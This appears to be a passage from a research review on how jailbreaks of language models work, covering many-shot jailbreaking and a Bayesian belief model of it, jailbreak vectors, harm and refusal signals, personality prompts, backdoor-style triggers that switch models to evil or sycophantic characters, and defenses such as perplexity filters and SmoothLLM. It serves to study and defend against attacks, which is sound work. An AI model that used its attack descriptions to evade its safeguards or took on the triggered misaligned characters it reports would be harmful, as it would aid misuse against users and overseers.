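Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning both made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but the probability still rose as steeply with the number of examples. They also trained models specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, rewarding harmless responses, and tested them with longer attacks. This training also made a harmful answer less likely without examples, but hardly changed how steeply the probability rose as examples were added.

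"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from their prompts, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. Both results suggest that the attack works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it might be hard to prevent the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples.

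### The belief model

The power law describes how the attack grows but doesn't explain why. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that each example is evidence about which concept the model should act on. Their formula is a version of the persona mixture with two competitors, the target persona c and its complement c′, which stands for any behavior that doesn't fit c. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule in logarithms gives

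log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log odds of the target persona c against c′. It is positive when c is more likely, negative when c′ is more likely, and 0 when they are equally likely. The right side contains the log odds before the model has seen any examples, written as b in the formula below, and the evidence from the prompt.

Suppose that every example contains an answer that fits c and not c′. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each one, so the total would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier measurements showed that language models gain less and less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example contributes A · n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. For large N, the sum of these contributions is approximately

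[A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Here γ measures how much the examples count overall, and α measures how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If A is 0.75 and α is 0.5, then γ is 1.5.

Steering adds another term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations extend along it. Adding m copies of the direction then adds a fixed amount, a · m, where a depends on the direction's length and m is the steering strength. The amount is the same whatever the prompt contains, so steering works like a change to the prior. The complete formula is

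log odds of the target persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

To turn the log odds into a probability, one calculates 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). The crossover, where the target persona becomes more likely than not, comes when the log odds reach 0. Solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The target persona starts with a probability of 0.25%. Without steering, the crossover is at (6 / 1.5)² = 16 examples. If steering away from the persona contributes −3, the crossover moves to (9 / 1.5)² = 36. The table also shows what happens if a developer halves γ to 0.75 instead of steering.

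| Examples | Original values | With steering of −3 | With γ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 50% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 36 | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 144 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The original column shows why the attack can seem to start working suddenly. The log odds rise smoothly, with each example adding less than the one before, but the probability stays low at first and then climbs quickly as the log odds pass 0.

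Lowering the prior delays the switch but doesn't rule it out, because b is fixed and γN^(1−α) grows without limit as N increases. This is a case of Wolf and colleagues' theorem that a long enough prompt can bring out any component with nonzero weight. A long delay also requires a very large reduction in the prior. To move the crossover from 16 examples to 1,600, a developer would have to lower b from −6 to −60, which means a starting probability of about 1 in 10^26. Lowering γ from 1.5 to 0.15 instead would have the same effect. If γ fell to 0, the examples would carry no evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.25% however many the attacker added.

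In these terms, the training that Anil and colleagues studied seems to have lowered b and left γ roughly unchanged. The match is approximate because the two formulas describe slightly different curves.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set associated with a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model had to answer yes or no to whether it would make each statement. The answer that fitted the persona was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model that always answered yes would have scored no better than chance. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength in both directions.

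For each persona, they fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and measured crossovers was 0.97. Two other models of similar size, from Alibaba and Google, gave similar results, although the crossover correlation was lower for Alibaba's model, at 0.91.

These fits are close, but the test was easier than it may sound. The researchers withheld data from some steering strengths and fitted the formula to data from stronger and weaker steering of the same persona in the same model. The formula therefore only had to interpolate between smoothly varying results. It did not predict when a new model would give way or how a new persona would behave. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples for each number of examples,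 so it describes a typical prompt and may be less accurate for any particular one.

The main experiments use small models, yes-or-no questions and two competing concepts. A March 2026 revision relaxes some of these limits. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was again 0.98, and the model took on the personas after only a few examples. In another test, with three possible answers, the model had to learn a systematic swap of the labels positive, neutral and negative from examples of labeled financial news sentences. The correlation was 0.96, but the formula still compares only two concepts, the normal labels and the swapped ones.

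The label test supports the formula but makes it weaker evidence for the persona account. Swapping the labels on financial news involves no character. If the same equation describes both that task and the adoption of a psychopath's opinions, then c can stand for any pattern the model might follow, and a good fit doesn't show that the pattern is a persona.

When steering exceeded a certain strength, which varied between personas, the answers moved closer to chance. In at least one small model, steering had no clear effect. None of the personality questions involved a request for dangerous help, so applying these crossovers to real jailbreaks is still an extrapolation.

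### Defenses since 2024

Later work has found at least one way to reduce the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real user and assistant markers in the invented conversation. The other half used imitations, which an attacker would need if the host stripped the real markers from users' messages.

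When an attacker had to use imitation markers, the slope after this training was flat or slightly reversed on three of four sets of attacks and about half as steep as before on the fourth. With 48 harmful examples in the prompt, one judge rated 98% of the trained model's responses to harmful requests as appropriate, compared with 56% before training. On attacks that taught the model to insult the user, the figure rose from 4% to 100%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before. It could still learn from examples to label the digits in a string as odd or even, a new task. This is some evidence that a defense need not sacrifice in-context learning.

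In the belief model, the training seems to have lowered γ for harmful patterns and left it unchanged for a harmless one. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers for their success where Anil and colleagues had failed, because the training did not generalize without the markers. But they studied only one small model, with prompts of at most about 8,000 tokens. On the set where some slope remained, they projected that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, several times more than they could test.

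They also tried to help the model tell its own words from a user's imitation of them by steering it along directions meant to represent who had written a passage. This fits the persona account, because an invented conversation should be poor evidence about the Assistant if the model knows that the user wrote it. The steering was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also interfered with ordinary learning from examples.

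Other defenses add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals in front of a long attack, which lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the attack lowered the rate to 2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that the effect of a refusal example also depends on its position. They added one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that contained 32 harmful examples. The success rate was 58.0% with the refusal example at the beginning of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the attacker's final request. This last placement caused almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

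This result is hard to reconcile with the current belief model, which counts examples and ignores their order. With the invented values above, 32 harmful examples give the target persona a probability of 92%, and one contrary example anywhere in the prompt should lower that only to about 89%. Evidently, either recent text counts for more, or a refusal near the point where the answer begins affects the model in some way other than as one more piece of evidence. Suffixes also act near that point, so the end of the prompt seems to matter a great deal for both attack and defense.

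The attack is also weaker against some newer models. Using 256 examples and no added defense, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3, both released by 2025. The rates still rose with the number of examples.

### A bad speaker or an obliging one

A model that complies after a hundred examples might have inferred that the speaker is malicious, or just that the speaker does what users ask. More narrowly still, it might have learned to answer questions on the topics it has seen. Only the first inference gives the model a new character in the full sense, with traits that should show up in unrelated conversation.

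| What the model has inferred | A harmful request on a new topic | An ordinary request for advice | A question about its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is malicious | Likely to comply | Bad or spiteful advice | Callous answer |
| The speaker complies with users | Likely to comply | Normal advice | Normal answer |
| The speaker answers questions on these topics | Refuses | Normal advice | Normal answer |

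All three rows predict success on the original kind of request, so that success cannot distinguish them. Anil and colleagues provide some evidence from requests on new topics. Examples about discrimination alone did not lead Claude 2.0 to comply with requests involving deception, but examples from a range of other topics did. The failure with a single topic counts against the idea that any run of harmful answers makes the model infer a generally malicious speaker. The success with several topics fits either a malicious speaker or an obliging one.

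Ordinary requests for advice are the better test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran a similar test. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, then asked it unrelated questions. When the harmful answers were presented as examples of how an assistant responds, 28.6% of Gemini's answers to strictly unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.1% when they were presented as excerpts from documents. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when it had seen the assistant examples, but suggested learning a few phrases and meeting people when it had seen the document excerpts.

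Nobody had asked for bad advice, so something broader than compliance had clearly spread. But the effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. A set of open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

Other results from the same study fit poorly with the idea that the model infers what kind of character it is playing. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in a real conversation history, as the assistant's own earlier turns, and then asked a new question without telling the model to continue in the same way. At most 4.8% of the answers were misaligned, even though the model's own past behavior should have been excellent evidence of its character. When the models were explicitly told to continue the earlier pattern, the share in Gemini rose to around half, and it rose almost as much when the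 harmful answers came from a software tool instead of the assistant. Gemini seems to have been imitating whatever text it was told to imitate. Grok followed the assistant's history much more than the tool's, as one would expect if it mattered whose behavior it was continuing.

The examples in that study also differ from those in a jailbreak. Giving reckless advice to someone who wanted good advice is strong evidence of malice or incompetence, but giving a vandal the instructions he asked for is much weaker evidence, because an obliging person might do the same. If the model is inferring character at all, a real many-shot jailbreak should therefore affect the model's answers to ordinary questions less than the reckless advice did.

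*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether the examples work as evidence. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples, and harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones. The ordinary Assistant answers harmless questions too, so in the belief model such examples should add nothing to the log odds of a malicious or unusually obliging speaker. However, most of these tests also included an instruction that pushed the model toward harmful behavior, and the models were much more resistant when the instruction was safe. Long prompts may have weakened the models' resistance to the harmful instruction, which would be a different process from the one Anil and colleagues described.

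Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded activations at the end of a fixed harmful request as they increased the number of harmful examples before it from 1 to 16. In two small models, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. The researchers interpret the examples as temporary fine-tuning, in which processing the prompt has roughly the effect of training on it. Their derivation relies on a first-order approximation, and it doesn't show whether the imitated training would teach malice, compliance or a habit of answering.

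As with the refusal direction, the movement doesn't show whether the model has stopped detecting the harm or only stopped refusing. It would be more informative to measure a persona vector for malice while the model answers ordinary questions after the same examples. If the projection rose with each example, the model would be accumulating evidence that the character is bad. If it stayed flat while compliance with harmful requests increased, the model would have learned only that this speaker complies.

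## Tests of whether the two accounts describe different attacks

Most experiments on jailbreaks test only one family of attack, so they can't show whether a suffix and a role-play work in the same way. A few studies take the same measurements across many families. If every family produced the same change inside the model, the perturbation and persona accounts would describe the same process in different terms, but if the changes differed, each account could be right about its own attacks.

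### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak, including role-plays, demands about style, requests split into pieces and optimized suffixes. They tried them with 352 harmful requests on four open chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they recorded the activations at the end of the instruction with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences:

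v = mean of [a(request with jailbreak) − a(request alone)]

They call v a jailbreak vector. They then reran attacks that had succeeded, subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations at every token. If two jailbreaks work in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector from one should not stop the other.

The vectors did stop other jailbreaks. Every attack in the test had succeeded before steering. Steering with a vector from a single type cut the average success rate across all types to between 0% and 14%. A vector from suffixes optimized for each request cut it to 0% on the three models where those suffixes worked well enough to test. A vector from a role-play with an evil confidant cut it to between 0% and 11%. Random vectors of the same length left 57% to 71% of the attacks working. The jailbreak vectors also resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4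 and 0.6. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that the jailbreaks share a component.

This component could reflect the outcome that all successful jailbreaks share, which is that the model complies instead of refusing. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one tracking how close the model is to refusing and the other tracking which character it is playing. A suffix changes them by (−4, −2) and a role-play changes them by (−4, 2). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although they move the character in opposite directions. Subtracting the suffix vector from the role-play's change leaves (0, 4). The tendency to refuse is back to normal, so the attack fails, but the model is further from its usual character than it was with the role-play alone.

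The same study contains signs of such differences. When the researchers plotted the changes in activations, attacks of the same type clustered together. This was true even of the suffixes, though each was a different unreadable string. In two of the four models, prompts with an evil persona formed one group and prompts that used fiction formed another.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict which attempts would succeed, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. For methods included in the training data, accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then retrained the classifiers, each time leaving out one of the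 ten most successful methods, and tested them on the omitted method. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. The researchers infer that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

The classifiers might also have failed because the methods varied greatly in strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing the method instead of detecting what makes an attempt succeed, which wouldn't help with a new method. Kirch and colleagues also caution that a universal feature might exist in a form their classifiers can't detect. But the features they found were more than labels for known attacks, because steering with the classifiers changed how often the models complied. Steering guided by a small neural network had larger and more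 reliable effects than steering along a straight line, so a single direction probably misses some of what affects compliance.

The two studies are compatible if different attacks cause the same loss of refusal in different ways. Subtracting any jailbreak vector restores refusal, however the attack removed it. A classifier that has learned how known attacks work can still miss one that works differently.

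Attacks can also be compared by how well they transfer between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 20 open models and 33 attacks. A jailbreak transferred more often when it was strong on the original model and when the two models' activations had a similar structure on harmless prompts. To test whether similarity contributes to transfer, the researchers trained one model in each of three pairs on the other's answers to harmless questions. This made the two models more similar, and a larger share of the jailbreaks that worked on the retrained model then also worked on its partner. The researchers had not changed the partner, so weaker safety in that model can't explain the increase.

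Persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes this to concepts that models share, which an attack in natural language can use, whereas a cipher relies on the quirks of one model. In the dispute about images, persona jailbreaks would then count as features and ciphers as bugs. But a cipher also fails if the second model cannot read it, and poor transfer would then be evidence about reading ability, not about how the attack works. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded requests that GPT-4 answered.

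### Separate signals for harm and refusal

If jailbreaks work in different ways, researchers should be able to tell them apart by measuring more than refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the answer. They first examined the model's mistakes on plain requests, such as harmful requests that it accepted. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests were close to those for harmful requests that the model refused. By the end of the template, they were closer to those for harmless requests that it accepted. The earlier position thus mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse.

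Zhao, Huang and colleagues extracted a harm direction from the earlier position. Steering a model along either this direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so they could not tell the two directions apart by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

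The refusal half of this test is less convincing. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected on the forum LessWrong that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply promote the words models use when they refuse. An unchanged "No" could also mean that the steering had little effect. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, since a direction that only triggered refusals would not produce it.

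For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the activations still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks on these two measures and finds that each produces a different pattern while the model processes the prompt.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play as an unrestricted character | Remains | Falls |
| Request that another language model has reworded | Falls below zero | Active |
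| Request disguised as computer code | Falls | Falls |

The code attack produces activations close to those of harmless prompts, as expected if it hides what the user wants. In the role-play, the harm signal is active but the model does not refuse. In the reworded request, even the refusal signal is active, yet the model answers. A single refusal direction therefore can't explain all three attacks. In the role-play and the reworded request, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but *HARC* finds that this came too late to change the response.

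Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that most successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction, but the size of the drop did not match the success rate. On the Qwen model they tested, the evil confidant role-play succeeded 97% of the time with a comparatively small drop. This agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' results for role-play, and it also doesn't settle whether the model is playing an indifferent character or is still the Assistant but has an excuse.

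The evidence is still divided on whether suffixes hide the harm in a request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that harm directions vary across risk categories more than the refusal direction does. An average harm direction could therefore miss a suffix's effect on a particular kind of request, which may be one reason the evidence is divided.

These studies suggest that jailbreaks work in several different ways that all lead the model to stop refusing, though the reworded request in *HARC* doesn't fit even that description neatly. But a persona might change more than harm and refusal. None of the comparisons measured the model's character, so they can't show that a new persona is what makes role-play work differently.

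### Whether suffixes change concepts as well as refusal

If a suffix had brought out a persona, a broader set of measurements might reveal it. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each concept in a pair, starting from shared setups so that the stories would differ in little besides the concept. Each pair's vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories. Chen and colleagues built persona vectors in much the same way, but from a model's answers to questions.

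Scherbakov and colleagues then added optimized suffixes to harmful requests and compared activations with and without the suffix to find which concepts had shifted most. They measured activations at the last template token, before the model had written anything. Across models, the suffixes shifted activations toward generating harmful content, disclosing secrets, pursuing a proxy in place of the real objective, and gaming the system that scores a model's answers. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling a request written in cipher.

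The suffixes were unreadable strings, so the shift toward ciphers suggests that Qwen processed them partly as coded messages. This would fit Duan and colleagues' finding that models can extract meaning from text that looks like noise to people.

The shift toward harmful content is compatible with the earlier findings, in which jailbreaks lowered the harm signal, because the two vectors measure different things. The earlier vector came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it tracks what the user has asked. The story vector comes from comparing stories in which someone produces harmful content with stories in which someone does not, so it tracks what a speaker does. A model that is about to comply could score low on the first and high on the second. The shift toward harmful content may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give, in which case any successful jailbreak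 should produce it, whatever its mechanism.

To test whether the shifts mattered, Scherbakov and colleagues steered the models against these shifts during the attacks. As a control, they steered in random directions at matched strength. They scored the responses from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates how useful a response is for the harmful request.

| Model | Mean harm score without steering | Steering against the harmful concepts | Steering in random directions |
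|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |

In Qwen, steering against the concepts removed 85% of the harm score. Random directions removed 28%, so about a third of the effect did not depend on choosing the right concepts. In Llama, steering against the concepts removed only 41% of the score, but random directions made almost no difference, so nearly all of the effect was specific to the concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore have good evidence that these directions influence suffix attacks in both models. The result for random directions in Qwen also suggests that the attacks on that model were fragile.

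This fragility gives the perturbation account some support. A search tunes a suffix to one model's exact computations, so a push in a random direction may be enough to disrupt it. A role-play that worked through its meaning should withstand such a push better. However, in Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's experiments, random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of successful attacks on average, and those attacks included role-plays. Some attacks failed only because the model's answers were broken. With one role-play on Qwen, the random vector cut the success rate to 30% because its replies broke off after a few words.

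Incoherent answers could also explain part of the drop with suffixes, because Scherbakov and colleagues steered the models strongly. At the strength in the table, the added vector was half as long as the model's typical activations. The steered models refused at most 0.6% of harmless prompts, so steering did not make them refuse everything, but this check did not measure the quality of their answers. A fair test of fragility would apply the same random steering to suffixes and role-plays with equal initial success rates, and count only coherent refusals as failed attacks.

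A shift toward harmful content is also not enough to show a persona, because a persona should bring unrelated traits with it. If a suffix brought out a cruel character, the activations should also move toward cruelty. The 1,036 concepts are well suited to this test because they include compassion, cruelty and the main personality traits. But Scherbakov and colleagues highlight the concepts that moved most, and these describe breaking rules and gaming objectives more than temperament. Other concepts may also have moved, but less. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove that the named concept is active, because the score can come from a nearby direction.

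Such a list of concepts can also be interpreted after the fact to fit either account. Someone who favors the persona account could read secret disclosure and proxy objectives as signs of an untrustworthy character, while someone who favors the perturbation account could read them as signs that a string has pushed the Assistant's activations into an unusual state. A comparison with random or failed suffixes would help most. Arditi and colleagues used random suffixes as a control for the refusal signal, and the same control could show which concept shifts are specific to successful suffixes.

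### How a personality changes the effect of a fixed attack

The comparisons so far have treated suffixes and personas as alternatives, but Park and colleagues combined them. They kept each attack unchanged and varied only an ordinary personality in the system prompt. They tested seven open models, three attacks and the five main traits of personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above its default value.

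The table gives some of the results. One attack relied on the model's token probabilities, and the other evolved from human-written prompts.

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, token probabilities | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, evolved prompts | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
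| Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evolved prompts | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, evolved prompts | 8% | 10% | 8% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

No trait had a consistent effect. An agreeable personality lowered the success of the evolved prompts from 54% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 8% to 18% in Mistral. Each cell had only 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but these changes are too large to dismiss as noise.

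The effect of personality also depends on the attack, which is a statistical interaction. Conscientiousness raised the log odds of a successful attack on Llama-2-7B by about 4.2 when the attack used token probabilities, but did not raise them when it used evolved prompts.

Disruption could explain the falls in success but not the rises. Each attack was tuned without the personality prompt, so adding the prompt could disrupt it, much as random directions disrupted suffixes in Qwen. A drop from 54% to 2% might therefore have little to do with agreeableness. For success to rise from 2% to 58%, however, the personality must have made the model more vulnerable to the attack.

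Park and colleagues also tested whether a personality prompt's meaning mattered or only its wording. They wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt for Llama-2-13B and the attack that used token probabilities.

| Trait | Original prompt | Average of ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
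| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |

The order of the traits stayed the same, and the choice of trait explained 73.5% of the variation among the paraphrases. If the prompts had acted only as meaningless extra tokens, this order should have disappeared. Wording still had a large effect, since every trait's average was higher than the result for its original prompt. Compared with the 14% success rate when no personality was assigned, the original agreeable prompt seemed to protect the model, while its paraphrases on average made it more vulnerable.

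Practical roles had similarly large effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as an English tutor and a data analyst. In Llama-2-13B, these changed the success rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%. In Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised it, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The data analyst was among the riskiest roles for the smaller model, at 74%, but slightly lowered the rate for the larger one, to 12%. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over evenly from the default setting to others. This also fits the persona account, on which the Assistant's habits might be weaker under unfamiliar roles, even if the model doesn't take on a character who wants to cause harm.

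The rise from 2% to 58% did not recur on two other sets of harmful requests, where the same attack on Llama-2-7B never succeeded, with or without a personality. The judge for these sets looked only for stock refusal phrases and tended to count too many successes, so the zeros are credible. Success rates for other models still varied with personality. On one of the sets, Llama-2-13B's rate was 27% by default and ranged from 7% to 50% with a personality. The interaction is therefore real, but the rise from 2% to 58% depends on a particular model, attack and set of requests.

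Park and colleagues found their refusal-related direction by training a classifier on successful and failed attacks. When they trained it on personality prompts and tested it on role prompts, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89, so the direction is useful beyond one kind of prompt. But a direction fitted to success will reflect whatever distinguishes successful attacks, so it can't identify the mechanism. Measuring the models' position on the Assistant Axis in the same conversations would help identify it.

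### A short trigger that changes the character

In the persona account's standard example, a long scene gets the model to adopt a character. But the formula for the mixture of personas has no term for length, so a single word would have the same effect if it were equally strong evidence.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned to change character when a short trigger comes before the user's message. Half of the training examples included the trigger, and their answers showed an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, depending on the version of the model. The other half paired the same messages, without the trigger, with ordinary, helpful answers. The messages did not ask for anything unsafe, so the models were learning a manner of answering rather than a list of forbidden instructions.

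Adding the trigger then sharply increased the trained trait, which was otherwise almost absent from the models' answers, while the other two traits stayed low. In the evil version of Qwen, projections onto an evil persona vector rose along with the behavior. Without the trigger, the models also refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. Given both the trigger and a prompt that suited the character, they provided usable harmful help for 44% to 95% of the requests. Similar prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time on untuned models.

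For comparison, the researchers used an older kind of planted trigger, training models to answer harmful requests directly whenever it appeared. These models often agreed to help but then offered nothing usable, and their success rate was 0% under the same standard. A model could therefore agree to help without acting in character. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model had different training examples and the researchers also gave the character versions prompts that suited the character.

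The hallucinating character's success rate of 82% to 88% is harder to explain this way, because a speaker who makes up facts has no obvious reason to help with harmful requests. The training may have linked the trigger to a general loss of restraint as well as to hallucination. The automated judge may also have mistaken some invented instructions for usable ones.

Even so, these models show that a very small change to the input can switch a broad pattern of behavior. Some triggers were rare words that would mean nothing to a reader, so they would fit within the usual limits on a perturbation. The others included an explicit label for the character, which is better described as a short instruction. A defender who knew only the length of the change could not tell that it had changed the model's character.

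The experiment does not show that ordinary suffixes do the same. The researchers trained the link between trigger and character into the model, whereas an attacker using a suffix has to work with links the model already has. The persona measurements are also correlational, as *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* acknowledges, so they don't show that the trigger works through the persona vector.

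### Size of the input change and kind of internal change

How much an attack changes the input is separate from what it changes inside the model. Both short strings and long passages can bring out a different persona or distort how the Assistant responds.

The table places the main attacks on both dimensions. Its judgments about internal changes are interpretations of the evidence, and better measurements could change most of them.

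| Attack | Change to the input | Internal change with the best support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack | Short and unreadable | Attention moves from the request to the suffix, and refusal weakens; no clear change of character | Strong for refusal, weak on character |
| Trigger planted by fine-tuning | A word or short phrase | Change of character | Fairly strong, but researchers created the link |
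| Request disguised as code | Large change in form, little change in what the user wants | Harm and refusal signals both weaken | Moderate |
| Role-play | Long and readable | Refusal weakens while the model still registers harm; movement away from the Assistant | Moderate; an excuse or a fictional frame may contribute |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Very long and readable | Growing tendency to continue the pattern | Strong for the growth, weak on character |
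| Fixed attack with an ordinary personality | Readable addition that seems harmless | Personality changes the model's vulnerability to the attack | Strong for some models, but it varies by request |

Suffixes and role-plays lie at opposite corners, which is why each became the standard example for one account. The planted trigger, at a third corner, combines a small change to the input with a change of character. The code attack, at the fourth, combines a large change in form with an apparent failure to recognize harm.

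Among ordinary jailbreaks, role-play fits the persona account best. OpenAI's toxic persona feature was much more active on persona jailbreaks than on others, a difference that tests of harm and refusal alone could not have revealed. Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to place on the second dimension, because the belief model describes how its effect grows but doesn't show that the pattern is a persona.

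Researchers have not yet shown that a short, meaningless string can switch the persona of a model not trained to respond to it. Until they do, small input changes and persona changes may rarely appear together in ordinary models. That pattern would reflect which attacks people have found and measured, since neither account implies it.

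## Defenses built on the perturbation account

If the perturbation account is right, a developer can try to detect the changes that make up a jailbreak, disrupt them, or train the model to ignore them. A defense that works should then also stop untested attacks that are unnatural or fragile in the same way. How much it protects against depends on the allowed set of changes it assumes. The earliest defenses assumed a narrow set, and later ones widened it until it included role-play.

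### Filters for improbable text

The suffixes of 2023 look strange, and a filter can measure how strange. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

A request whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, whatever its length. If the request has 20 tokens and an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity rises to about 447, so a filter that blocks anything above 100 would catch the attack. But if the request has 180 tokens, the same suffix raises the perplexity only to about 37, and the filter misses it. Some filters therefore check short windows of the text separately.

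*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions of the filter. Each caught every optimized prompt but let through all of the plain harmful requests, which are written in normal English. Filtering also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. Attacks adapted to the filter nearly always got past the whole-prompt version, and about one in five got past the windowed version.

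*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found the same pattern. A perplexity filter separated standard suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but adapted suffixes had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts, so no threshold could have blocked them without also blocking ordinary text. The improbability of early suffixes was evidently a side effect of how the searches worked, and suffixes can work without it.

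Some jailbreaks, such as a comic play or a long series of questions and answers, consist of ordinary sentences. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that perplexity filters are less effective against attacks other than suffixes.

### Voting over randomly edited copies

Another early defense relies on the fragility of adversarial prompts. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing, a method from image research that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. It makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. The defense then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

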